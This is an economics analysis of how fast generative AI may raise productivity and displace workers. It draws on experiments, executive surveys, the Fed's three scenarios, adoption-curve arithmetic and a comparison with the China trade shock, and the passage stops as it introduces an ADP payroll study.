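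Some extra work also produces little for the economy as a whole. Suppose ten consulting firms compete for the same contract and AI lets each write a far better bid. Any one firm would lose business if it stopped using AI, yet together they still win only one contract. The same goes for job applications, advertisements and legal letters written mainly in reply to other legal letters.

The quality of work can also stagnate or fall when a task is beyond what an AI model does well, or when people rely on the model too much, as Rinehart (2026) noted in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. If a colleague has to fix the result, her time belongs in the productivity calculation, but a study of only the person who wrote the first draft won't include it.

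Other errors make the formula's estimate too low. The formula measures savings on things the economy already produces, so it leaves out new products. A drug that nobody could make before has no old cost to reduce. The formula is also an approximation that works only for fairly small changes. If AI made software ten times cheaper to write, companies would order much more of it, including programs they would not have considered at the old price.

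Research is probably the most important omission. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention that helps people invent. Cheaper legal drafting raises productivity once, while faster research could raise it year after year. If better research added only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, productivity would be 2 per cent higher after 20 years, well over three times the gain in the invented example. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. But a discovery has to be turned into a product and sold before it affects output per hour, so faster research is a reason to expect larger gains later and can't explain much of the growth since 2023.

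### What do experiments find?

Experiments can measure the saving on a task by comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. One of the best known followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Beginners gained most, and the most experienced agents gained very little, apparently because the assistant passed on what the good agents already knew. In three trials at large companies, software developers with an AI coding assistant completed roughly a quarter more tasks, though the margin of error was wide. Yotzov and colleagues cite both studies, along with others that found gains in writing, consulting and legal analysis.

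A trial by METR, the group that measures AI's time horizons, had the opposite result. In early 2025 it asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect today. But the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. There is less reason to think people have become better at judging AI's effect on their work, and most surveys about AI and productivity rely on such impressions.

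Researchers also tend to choose tasks where they expect AI to help and where they can count the results. Customer support suits an experiment because each call is a separate job and software already records when it ends. A human resources manager's output would be much harder to count. The average saving across published experiments is therefore likely to overstate the saving in ordinary work, so the 20 per cent in the invented example looks fairly generous.

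AI can produce large gains in a few tasks without a visible effect on total productivity. In March, Goldman Sachs reported gains of about 30 per cent in two uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). If each of those uses made up 1 per cent of the economy's costs, a 30 per cent saving on both would raise productivity by 0.6 per cent, spread over several years.

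### What do executives report?

Executives can see a whole company, including the time that people save on one job and waste on another. Yotzov and colleagues, including Nick Bloom, who spoke at the Fed's conference, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used existing survey panels, three of them run by central banks. The Atlanta Fed's staff verify the American respondents' identities and don't pay them, which avoids a common problem in online surveys, where many respondents pose as executives to collect a fee.

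Of the respondents, 89 per cent said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90 per cent said it had made no difference to the number of employees. The researchers estimated that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29 per cent and that its average effect on employment was almost exactly zero. The largest productivity gain reported by any British industry was 0.8 per cent, in information and communications.

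Expectations for the next three years were much higher. The researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees, who agreed that productivity would rise but not that jobs would go:

| Who was asked | Expected effect on productivity | Expected effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| American executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| American employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

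The executives' forecast amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. British firms that expected to shrink said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. The productivity forecast for the United States works out at about three-quarters of a percentage point a year, a large addition to growth of 2.1 per cent. The gain would exceed Acemoglu's ten-year limit within the first year. But 60 per cent of executives expected no effect on their firm's productivity, so the average depends on a minority.

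The estimate also depends on the percentages the researchers assigned to executives' answers. Executives chose from five options, in which a "small" gain meant below 5 per cent and a "large" one meant above. The researchers counted these as 2.5 and 7.5 per cent. A quarter of executives expected a small gain and 12 per cent a large one, which gives an average of about 1.5 per cent before subtracting the losses a few expected. But the same answers are also consistent with an average of about 1.0 per cent, if "small" typically meant 1 per cent and "large" meant 6, or about 2.4 per cent, if "small" meant 2.5 and "large" meant 15.

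"No impact" is also an imprecise answer. Sales per employee rise and fall for many reasons, so an executive whose firm gained half a per cent from AI would have no way of noticing. If every firm in the country had gained that much and every executive had answered "no impact", the survey would have recorded zero. It can rule out large, widespread gains up to last winter, but not gains of the size that Hulten's theorem implies.

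Sales per employee is also a flawed measure of productivity. A company that lays off its designers and hires an outside agency will have higher sales per employee, even though nobody has become more efficient. And the survey covers existing firms, so it misses the start-ups that may be getting the most from AI.

Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by saying that executives in these panels predict their own firms' sales and employment well, but their data support a more modest claim. In one comparison, covering nearly 36,000 forecasts, a firm that expected its sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than another firm's went on to grow only about 5 points faster. Those forecasts were informative, but they covered ordinary business one year ahead. Predicting AI's effects over three years is harder, and the executives doing it used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

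Executives revise their forecasts in response to events. Between early 2025 and the following winter, British executives raised their estimate of the coming productivity gain from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent. Another survey round this autumn would be more useful than further argument about the last one, which closed before Anthropic's sales began their steepest climb.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of American executives, found a more optimistic view of AI's current effects. Respondents reported positive effects on productivity and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. But the measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. METR's programmers also overestimated how much AI helped them, so some of the difference may be wishful thinking.

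The executives may be reporting real gains before they show up in the results. Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. A company can improve a product in March and wait until the following year for customers to notice. If this delay is common, the executives may yet be proved right, and a calculation based on saved hours will miss much of what their companies have gained. Some of the higher demand will have come at the expense of competitors, though, and that part adds nothing to the economy.

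### Talk on earnings calls

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examines how executives of listed companies talk about productivity on their quarterly earnings calls with investors. Companies increasingly mention AI when they describe improvements, although the effect isn't clear in aggregate data.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expects such talk to signal the boom. He was not surprised that the Fed's staff saw little effect so far, but he thinks businesses will be eager to report the gains when they come (Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, a comment on the staff paper). He is surely right, but businesses are already eager to report gains. A chief executive who has spent heavily on AI has to justify it to shareholders, and one who has spent nothing may want to look modern. Executives answering a central bank's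 survey have no shareholders to impress, and nearly nine in ten of them reported no effect.

Earnings calls would be more useful if researchers counted claims that someone could check later. A statement like "AI is transforming how we work" is too vague to check, but Chewy has forecast its AI savings for the 2027 financial year, and investors can ask about that forecast when the year is over.

### Could the gains be there but hidden?

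The official statistics could be missing a gain that has already happened. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out that the national accounts have no line for AI. The two economists work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, and they tried to estimate AI's effect indirectly from its industry data. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs, but the results were less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became pervasive. This evidence is encouraging but weak. As with the national figures, the answer depends on when one thinks the effect should have started.

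The clearest sign of a gain comes from the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI arrived, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. A gain would be expected to appear in this sector first, because its firms use AI more than any others and AI helps programmers more than other workers.

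It is still hard to be sure that AI is the cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut jobs, which would raise output per hour with or without AI. Some of them also sell AI, and a company whose chatbot sells well will look more productive even if its staff work just as they did before. A better test would separate firms that make AI from firms that only use it. Even if AI caused the whole improvement, the effect on the national figures would be small. An industry that produces 6 per cent of the country's output and whose growth rises by 5 percentage points adds only 0.3 points to national growth.

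Other gains don't appear in the statistics at all. Most consumer use of ChatGPT is not for work. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a lease or help a child with algebra is better off, but national output doesn't rise, because nobody has sold anything. These benefits could be large. They don't help the Fed much, though, because they don't increase what businesses can supply or ease the pressure on prices.

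The hidden investment behind the productivity J-curve, such as staff time spent preparing for AI, matters more for a central bank. If such work has risen from nothing to 1 per cent of all working hours since 2022, measured output per hour would be about 1 per cent too low. That is as large as the whole gain from today's AI use, assuming a 20 per cent saving. Nobody knows the true share, but since most firms barely use AI, it could easily be 0.1 per cent.

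Weak productivity figures can't count against the idea that a gain is coming late. Share prices are little help in testing it during an AI boom, but economists could survey firms on how many hours their staff spend preparing data, training and redesigning work.

A change will also be slow to show up in the official data. Suppose AI's share of working hours doubles over the next two years, again with a saving of 20 per cent. By Hulten's formula, that would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Yet the official year-on-year rate moved by 0.9 points in one quarter at the end of 2025, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. The Fed could easily mistake the effect of AI for noise, even though it would be worth roughly $100 billion to the American economy in each of those two years.

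## How does the pace of adoption change the Fed's AI scenarios?

AI's effect on productivity is still too small to stand out in the national figures, so the Fed has to prepare without knowing how large the gains will be or when they will come. In his opening remarks on 16 November, Warsh described three ways the next few years could go. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes them most fully. The names in this table are labels for convenience and not Warsh's own:

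| Scenario | Growth | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | Persistently above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
| Displacement | Above its long-run average | Unemployment above the level consistent with full employment |
| Disappointment | A slowdown, then a recovery without the productivity gains | A "more notable" rise in unemployment |

Full employment is the highest level of employment the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. In the shared gains scenario, both workers and the owners of capital benefit from higher productivity. In the displacement scenario, AI replaces some workers instead of helping them, and they are slow to find new jobs. In the disappointment scenario, investors lower their expectations after heavy investment and a rise in share prices. Share prices then fall and the economy slows.

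Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". Pringle reports that staff at the Fed's Board produced them using "stylized, model-based frameworks", or simplified models that show how a few assumptions lead to a result. Warsh added that one could draw up many other outcomes, probably including the one that turns out to be most accurate. He also warned of people using AI to attack critical infrastructure, a danger that is not part of any of the three scenarios.

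The Fed published the speech as *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, republished it ten days later, according to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026). Press reports of the speech give no growth rate, unemployment rate, date or probability for any scenario, and the staff's models and results don't appear to be public. The November paper by Carollo and colleagues covers only AI's economic effects so far.

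Outsiders have published more. The economist Jason Furman has built a simulator on FRB/US, a model of the American economy developed at the Fed, and used it to trace the effects of the AI boom. Chinn (2026) reported on this work in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact* a week before the conference. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Charles Jones is one of the leaders of Warsh's task force. With modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. With substantial change, GDP rises by 8 per cent and employment in cognitive work falls by 4 per cent. In the extreme case, growth reaches 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

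These differences are enormous for four years. The model starts from different paths for AI's capabilities, and in the extreme case AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. But AI can do that work only if employers hand it over. If the economists in San Francisco were right, forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2030 isn't enough to choose between the three paths.

### Barr's three scenarios

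Nine months before Warsh's speech, Barr (2026) set out three similar scenarios in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* Under gradual adoption, AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies or a bit faster. Productivity grows at least as fast as in the late 1990s, and most workers whose jobs disappear have time to retrain. In what he called a "jobless boom", AI improves exponentially and firms adopt it extremely quickly. Start-ups drive out companies that can't adapt, and a large part of the population becomes almost unemployable. If AI stalls because it stops improving or investment collapses, it gives productivity a modest lift that fades.

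Barr and Warsh differ on what separates the good boom from the painful one. For Barr it is mainly speed, while for Warsh it is whether AI replaces workers or complements them, and how easily workers can move to other jobs. The economists' message matters more in Barr's version, because slow adoption by firms would make a jobless boom unlikely even if AI became extremely capable.

Barr thought in February that the evidence fitted gradual adoption best, though it didn't rule out something more extreme. He also thought industries might follow different scenarios at different speeds. This seems right, and it is a weakness of any set of national scenarios, because software companies could have a jobless boom while hospitals have hardly started using AI.

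### How adoption time affects growth

In *In Our Time*, his remarks at the Fed's annual symposium in Jackson Hole in August, Warsh (2026) asked whether AI would cause a significant, sustained rise in productivity, "and if so, when?" The S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted to the adoption of hybrid corn gives a rough way to answer the second question. The calculations below are an analysis of the scenarios, not the Fed's statement of how adoption enters them.

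Suppose AI use eventually reaches some ceiling, and let *s* be the fraction of that ceiling it has reached in year *t*. Rearranging Griliches' formula gives

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *b*(*t* − *m*)

where *b* is again the speed of the change and *m* is the year in which use is halfway to the ceiling. The left-hand side is −ln(9) when use is at 10 per cent of the ceiling and ln(9) when it is at 90 per cent. If the journey between those two points takes *T* years, then *b* × *T* = 2 × ln(9) = ln(81), or about 4.4. A logistic curve is steepest halfway up, where *s* rises by *b*/4 a year. So if AI finally raises productivity by a share *G*, and the gain arrives in proportion to use, its largest yearly contribution to growth is

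*G* × ln(81) ÷ (4*T*)

which is about 1.1 × *G* ÷ *T*.

The table assumes a final gain of 10 per cent and compares adoption over eight years with adoption over 20. It counts gains from when use reaches 10 per cent of its ceiling.

| | *T* = 8 years | *T* = 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest yearly contribution | 1.4 percentage points | 0.55 percentage points |
| Years until the peak | 4 | 10 |
| Gain after 18 months | 1.0% | 0.3% |
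| Gain after 4 years | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Gain after 8 years | 8.0% | 2.9% |
| Gain after 20 years | 9.0% | 8.0% |

The United States may be close to that starting point. People use generative AI in 6.3 per cent of working hours. Nobody knows the true ceiling, but if AI could eventually help in 60 per cent of working hours, current use would be about a tenth of it.

The longest horizon Warsh asked about at the conference was eighteen months. By then the two paths differ by only 0.7 per cent of output, and the yearly growth rate in the data can move by more than that in a single quarter. The Fed might therefore be unable to tell from the productivity figures which path the economy is on until about 2028 or later.

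Doubling the final gain, *G*, has the same effect on the peak as halving the time it takes to arrive, *T*. *G* depends mostly on the technology and *T* mostly on firms, although firms can also move sooner if AI improves. So even if the economists are right that firms determine *T*, the Fed can't work out the peak without an estimate of *G*.

#### What do recent trends imply for *T*?

Anyone can estimate *T* by fitting the curve to the growth in AI use so far. The answer depends a great deal on the measure:

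| Measure | Recent growth | Implied *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to AI businesses through Stripe | 103% in a year | about 6 years |
| Share of firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 17.3% to 24.6% in about 11 months | about 9 years |
| Share of working hours in which people use AI (St. Louis Fed) | 4.1% to 6.3% in about 21 months | about 16 years |

The estimate for payments assumes that spending is still far below its ceiling, and the estimate for firms assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. The ceiling hardly affects the estimate for hours, since any ceiling from 30 to 100 per cent of working hours gives a *T* of 15 to 17 years.

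Of the three measures, hours are the closest to the formula's input because they measure intensity of use. Sixteen years and a final gain of 10 per cent would give a peak of about 0.7 percentage points a year. But two survey results are weak evidence for a curve that runs into the 2040s. The hours data also exclude unsupervised agents and end before tokens became cheaper this autumn. Spending probably includes some of that extra use, which is one reason to think 16 years is too long.

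The curve is also too smooth. Its ceiling is fixed, but each new generation of AI may be able to help with more of the work. The curve shows productivity rising as soon as people use AI, while the J-curve suggests that measured gains come later and may follow a loss. Improvements in AI would raise the eventual peak, and reorganising would delay it.

### Slow adoption delays and flattens the shared gains

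Suppose productivity would grow by 1.5 per cent a year without AI. If adoption takes eight years, growth peaks at about 2.9 per cent, as strong as in the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If adoption takes 20 years, growth peaks at just over 2 per cent, about the same as in the past year. Warsh said in San Francisco that productivity growth "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside". With slow adoption it might never break out in this way, even though AI would eventually make the country about 10 per cent more productive.

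Barr also says in a footnote to his speech that the gains from earlier inventions fade, so the economy may need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual rate. In that case, AI could be a great success even though growth looked ordinary.

After eight years, output per hour is about 5 per cent lower on the slow path than on the fast one. For the American economy at its present size, that is well over $1 trillion in lost output a year. Most of the gap closes in the following 12 years, but the economy does not recover the output lost in the meantime.

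Even fast adoption doesn't quite produce the growth Warsh described, which stays "persistently" above its long-run average. On the eight-year path, AI adds at least 0.6 percentage points a year to growth for eight years, and then its contribution fades towards zero as use nears the ceiling. Growth stays high only if AI keeps getting better at more kinds of work, or if it leads to a steady supply of new inventions.

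Marc Andreessen told the conference that AI's economic impact would disappoint both the "utopians and the doomers", Brown reports, because regulation could limit job losses as well as growth. Andreessen's prediction isn't among Warsh's three scenarios, and it doesn't require AI to fail or share prices to crash.

In the formula, Andreessen is mostly describing a low *G* rather than a long *T*. Suppose the law prevents AI from changing half the economy, so that the final gain is 5 per cent instead of 10. If the other half adopts AI in eight years, the peak contribution is about 0.7 percentage points a year, the same as for a final gain of 10 per cent spread over 16 years. But an economy held back by law would stop at 5 per cent, while one with slow firms would eventually gain 10. The Fed couldn't distinguish the two cases from growth at the peak, but it might be able to by checking which industries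 were using AI.

### Slow adoption gives displaced workers more time

The same curve can describe job losses. Suppose AI eventually forces one worker in ten to find a different job, and each spends a year out of work. At the peak, about 1.4 per cent of the workforce would be between jobs because of AI if adoption took eight years, and 0.55 per cent if it took 20. American unemployment was 4.1 per cent when Warsh spoke at Jackson Hole. Adding these figures to that rate gives about 5.5 per cent with fast adoption and under 4.7 per cent with slow.

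If the search took six months, both additions would be half as large. In practice, the search would probably be shorter on the slow path, because fewer people would be looking for the same jobs at once. The same number of people eventually have to move on both paths.

Time also lets employers cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Take an occupation that AI will shrink by half. At the fastest point, it loses nearly 7 per cent of its original jobs each year if adoption takes eight years, but less than 3 per cent if adoption takes 20. If 4 per cent of the people still in the occupation retire or leave every year, employers on the slow path can make the whole cut by not replacing them. On the fast path they have to dismiss a lot of people. Not replacing anyone has its own victims, since young people who trained for the occupation find that no one is hiring. (The next section weighs the evidence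 on whether this has begun.)

Even if the country adopts AI slowly, some workers could see their jobs change quickly. With a national *T* of 20 years, each industry could still change in five, one after another. The start-ups described earlier make this fairly likely. Established insurers could put off reorganising for a decade, then all do it within the same two years once a new competitor starts to take their customers. For claims handlers that would be a jobless boom, even if the national unemployment rate barely moved.

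Firms might also concentrate their reorganisations in a recession, when they are already laying people off and interrupting work costs less because they have fewer orders. Job losses from reorganisation and from the recession would then happen at the same time. Barr warned that policymakers could find it hard to tell in real time whether a rise in unemployment was structural, meaning caused by a lasting change in the kinds of work employers need, or the result of an ordinary downturn.

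Firms could adopt AI quickly, in five years, without causing much unemployment if it mostly helps people do their existing jobs and customers buy more of what they produce. The total number of people who have to change jobs depends on what AI does and what customers want. Faster adoption means more of them have to change jobs at once.

### How AI could work and still disappoint investors

Warsh's disappointment scenario could happen even if AI works. Investors have paid for gains that arrive by a certain date, and they can lose money if those gains come late.

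Suppose investors spend $100 billion on chips for data centres. The chips last five years, and their earnings rise in proportion to AI use. If adoption takes eight years, as the investors expect, the chips will earn $130 billion over their life. If it takes 20 years instead, they will earn only about $62 billion, and the investors will lose $38 billion. AI works equally well in both cases, and people end up using it just as much, but with slower adoption the chips wear out or become obsolete before most of the customers arrive.

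In this example, the investors lose money if adoption takes more than about ten and a half years, only two and a half years longer than they expected.

How long the chips last matters almost as much as the speed of adoption. If they last three years instead of five, they earn about $53 billion even on the fast path. Barr noted that companies have usually written off computer chips over three years, but that some now write off AI chips over five years or more. He saw this as a possible sign that companies are installing AI equipment faster than their customers can adopt AI.

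Share prices can fall long before the chips wear out, because they depend on the profits investors expect over many years. If investors decide that the profits they expected in 2029 will come in 2033, that is enough to lower prices, even if nothing has gone wrong with AI or with sales so far. Warsh's statement that "expected returns could turn down" covers this case.

In an exchange published by his office, Senator Raphael Warnock asked Warsh what would happen to the economy if none of the big AI companies ever became profitable. Warsh answered that if they disappointed investors, "the capital markets would dry up for them". Warnock cited a Bloomberg analysis that put AI spending at about 8 per cent of GDP. If that figure is right, cutting AI spending by a quarter would remove spending worth 2 per cent of GDP, though foreign suppliers of chips and equipment would bear part of the loss.

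A fall in investment could slow adoption further. AI companies with less money would improve their models more slowly or charge more for them, which would give other firms less reason to reorganise. Barr also describes a risk that businesses may lose interest if they don't see quick improvements. On the J-curve, though, they should expect little improvement in the early years.

#### Railways and fibre-optic cables

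Barr offers two precedents. In the early 1890s, several prominent American railway companies went bankrupt after a great expansion of the network. Their failures weakened the banks that had lent to them and to related businesses, and were part of the background to the panic of 1893. In the early 2000s, telecommunications companies that had laid too much fibre-optic cable defaulted on their bonds, but the damage was more limited.

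Trains and fibre-optic cables both worked, so people went on using the railways long after 1893 and internet traffic later filled much of the spare cable. These precedents fit badly with the end of Warsh's scenario, in which the economy recovers "but without the productivity gains". That ending makes sense if AI can't do what investors hoped. If firms were just slow to adopt it, the gains would still come, perhaps after the original investors had lost their money and someone else had bought the data centres cheaply. The chips would be a poor bargain because they age quickly, but the buildings and power connections would last much longer.

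The difference between a failed technology and a late one matters to the Fed. Share prices fall and unemployment rises in both cases. After a failure, the economy's capacity to produce would grow no faster than before the boom, but after a delay it would start to grow faster at some point in the recovery.

#### Falling prices and rising sales

Investors could lose money even if AI raised productivity on schedule. At Jackson Hole, Warsh wondered how much of the benefit would go to AI companies, chipmakers and energy producers, and how much to the businesses and consumers who use AI. He also asked whether the price of tokens for older models would fall to the cost of producing them, and whether AI might help design a way of running AI that needs far less capital. Either change would help an insurer that buys AI, but would hurt an investor who had just paid for a data centre expecting computing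 power to stay scarce.

The rapid growth of AI companies' sales is a strong argument against expecting a crash soon. Barr said that most of the large technology companies paying for the build-out are very profitable, unlike many companies in the internet boom of the late 1990s. Today's companies could absorb losses that would have bankrupted a young telecommunications company. But they are also borrowing, and Barr cited one estimate that AI investment would require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. In his view, if AI disappoints, the main danger moves from the labour market to the financial sector.

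Data centres can also pay off for investors while most companies barely use AI, if the few firms that account for most of the AI spending on Ramp keep buying more. But the returns would then depend far more on a small number of customers, many of them start-ups that themselves rely on investors' money. If share prices fell, some of these customers could run short of cash at the same time as AI suppliers.

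Slow adoption therefore makes disappointment more likely only if investors expected faster adoption. Nobody can infer the expected *T* directly from share prices, because a high price could reflect expectations of fast adoption, a very large final gain or lasting profits for a few companies.

### Could new ideas raise growth without wide adoption?

Warsh's own argument for optimism could make much of this arithmetic irrelevant. He said AI might differ from other technologies because "it could supercharge idea generation". EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026) reports that he contrasted it with electricity and the internal combustion engine, because AI may speed up or even automate the creation of ideas. If he is right, a few firms that do a lot of research could raise growth for everyone, even if most offices still used AI only for simple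 tasks such as editing emails.

Unlike an hour of saved work, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. Suppose new ideas account for 1 percentage point of annual productivity growth, and the firms that produce 30 per cent of those ideas use AI to double their output. Annual growth rises by 0.3 percentage points, even if no other firm ever adopts AI. After 20 years productivity is about 6 per cent higher, not far short of the 8 per cent on the slow path in the earlier table. The extra growth continues for as long as those firms keep producing ideas at the higher rate, even as adoption nears a ceiling.

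This is a good reason not to measure AI's importance by the share of firms using it. It is also the best explanation of how Warsh could be right about persistently higher growth, which a one-off gain in efficiency can't produce.

But most ideas still have to spread. Hybrid corn came from a small number of breeders, and it raised American harvests only as farmers decided to plant it. A new way of building houses would spread only as thousands of builders chose to use it. For inventions like these, the slow step becomes adopting what AI helped to invent rather than adopting AI, and each invention has its own *T*.

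Research also has steps that AI can't easily shorten. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test on patients and get approved. Even if AI reduced the discovery time to nothing, patients would still wait six years. Companies could develop more drugs at once, but only if they found enough patients and money for the extra trials.

Barr thinks AI may become an "invention in the method of invention", and puts personal computers in the same category because they greatly expanded people's ability to invent things. But the productivity boom that followed personal computers lasted only about a decade. AI may do much more, since it can propose ideas as well as help people test them.

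According to Rugaber, Warsh said growth could stay well above its long-run average "if idea generation broadens". He didn't explain whether he meant more firms, more industries or more kinds of idea. But on any reading, a handful of laboratories wouldn't be enough, and the number of organisations that use AI well would matter again.

His argument is strongest for ideas built into products people already buy. When a chip designer finds a better layout, customers get the benefit the next time they replace their computers, without reorganising anything. An improvement to an AI model reaches its subscribers even faster. Discoveries in software and computing could therefore raise productivity with little delay, while those in medicine, construction and energy would have to wait for trials, permits and buyers.

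## Could office workers face a shock like the one from Chinese imports?

Office workers are unlikely to suffer as American factory towns did in the 2000s, because their jobs are spread more evenly across the country and many could switch to other work. But young people in occupations where AI can do part of the work already seem to be falling behind, and a recession could extend the losses to their older colleagues. The comparison that Central Banking reported is therefore weak on geography, but it is more useful for showing how a large loss can go unnoticed in national figures.

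### What happened to the factory workers?

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson did the best-known research on the China shock. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), they divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. They measured each zone's exposure to Chinese imports based on the industries it already had. Suppose furniture imports from China rise by $10,000 for every American furniture worker. A town where 20% of workers make furniture has an exposure of $2,000 per worker, while a city where 1% of workers do has an exposure of $100 per worker.

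Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture, and that demand would help local factories too. The three economists isolated the changes that began in China by using the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. They found that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people with factory jobs by about 0.6 percentage points.

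Estimates of the national job loss from Chinese imports vary. *AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, gives a range of 1 to 2 million. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs were lost between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and other local businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that China accounted for 59.3 per cent of the factory jobs lost between 2001 and 2019. Factories lost about 4 million jobs in that period, so China's share would be about 2.4 million.

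One reason for the range is that comparing places shows only how much worse the exposed ones did than the others. The comparison overstates the national loss if some of the lost work moved to less exposed places, and understates it if the damage spread everywhere.

Even a loss of 2.4 million jobs over a decade or so is small for the American economy, where layoffs and business closures end roughly 30 million jobs every year. But in many towns in the Midwest and South, displaced workers didn't move to growing areas and factories didn't switch to other products, though economists had expected both. So many people lost their jobs at once that local shops and services lost customers, and some of the jobless stopped looking for work.

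The losses fell mainly on the lowest-paid workers. Low-wage workers in the most exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings over the next 16 years, compared with similar workers elsewhere. The best-paid third lost almost nothing. EIG explains that better-paid workers tended to leave early, while low-paid workers often stayed until their employer carried out mass layoffs and then had to compete with their former colleagues for the few jobs left in town.

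### Where does the comparison fit?

EIG compares the workers most exposed to Chinese imports with those whose jobs AI might change. It counts a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. This table uses EIG's broadest group, people for whom at least half of their tasks are exposed:

| | Chinese imports | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers in the exposed group | 5% | 27% |
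| High school education or less | more than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Among the top third of earners | about a third | 43% |
| Exposure in the ten most exposed areas, relative to the average area | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

EIG concludes that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that came through the China shock well. This is a good argument about the average office worker, but it has two weaknesses.

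Educated workers coped well with Chinese imports partly because employers in other industries still wanted their skills. An engineer at a failing toy company could move to a medical-device maker. But an accountant who loses a job to AI may find that other employers are also using AI for their accounts.

The exposed group is also so large that even a small part of it is a lot of people. If 17 per cent of the group has a high school education or less, those people make up 4.6 per cent of all American workers, almost as large a share as the whole group most exposed to Chinese imports. They probably include many clerks and customer service representatives. The number who lose their jobs may be far smaller, since exposure measures only what AI could do, but their education protects them no better than the factory workers' education did.

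Office jobs are less geographically concentrated than the manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports. In Gardels's *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, Autor points out that millions of clerical jobs have already disappeared without anyone talking about a "clerical shock". "There is no clerical capital of America", he says. A secretary who lost her job in Chicago could look for work among thousands of other employers, while a furniture maker in a furniture town had far fewer to choose from.

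Exposure to AI is spread evenly across regions, but it can still be high everywhere. If 5 per cent of workers in an average area were highly exposed to Chinese imports, about 29 per cent would be in the ten most exposed areas. For AI, the equivalent figures would be 27 per cent and about 32 per cent. On this rough calculation, the share of workers exposed to AI in an ordinary American city is about as large as the share exposed to Chinese imports in the hardest-hit factory towns. If AI did replace most of these workers, they would have no unaffected region to move to.

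Autor sees only one similarity, speed, and calls AI "a big change that can happen quickly". EIG measures the rise in Chinese imports over 16 years, while two-fifths of American workers have started using AI in less than four. But workers lose their jobs only when an employer can do without them, and most of those workers use AI for a small part of their week. EIG also expects shortages of data centres and computing equipment to slow any attempt to replace millions of people.

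#### Who gains?

Trade with China gave American shoppers cheaper toys, shoes and electronics, and gave some businesses cheaper equipment, according to *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar. But when a furniture factory lost out to Chinese imports, its owner and workers both suffered. With AI, the employer usually gains even if some of its workers lose. Autor expects companies to welcome a technology that lets them produce the same amount with less, and doesn't expect AI to wipe out whole industries as Chinese imports did.

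This difference matters for the claim that firms set the pace, because an insurer can choose when to introduce AI, whereas the furniture maker had no say over when Chinese prices fell. The insurer can also use some of the savings to retrain its claims handlers or expand into new business. Barr cited research finding that AI replaced labour in particular tasks, but total employment changed little because workers moved to other tasks and firms hired elsewhere.

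An insurer loses much of that choice once a rival uses AI to cut its prices. If a start-up can sell the same policy for 30 per cent less, the older company is in much the same position as the furniture maker, and it may have to cut jobs before it has found other work for its staff. AI is most likely to cause something like a China shock in industries where customers can easily switch to a new supplier.

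### Are young office workers already losing out?

The most widely discussed evidence comes from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's monthly records of individual workers to track employment by age and occupation. It sorts occupations by how much AI could help with them and compares the more exposed ones with the rest.

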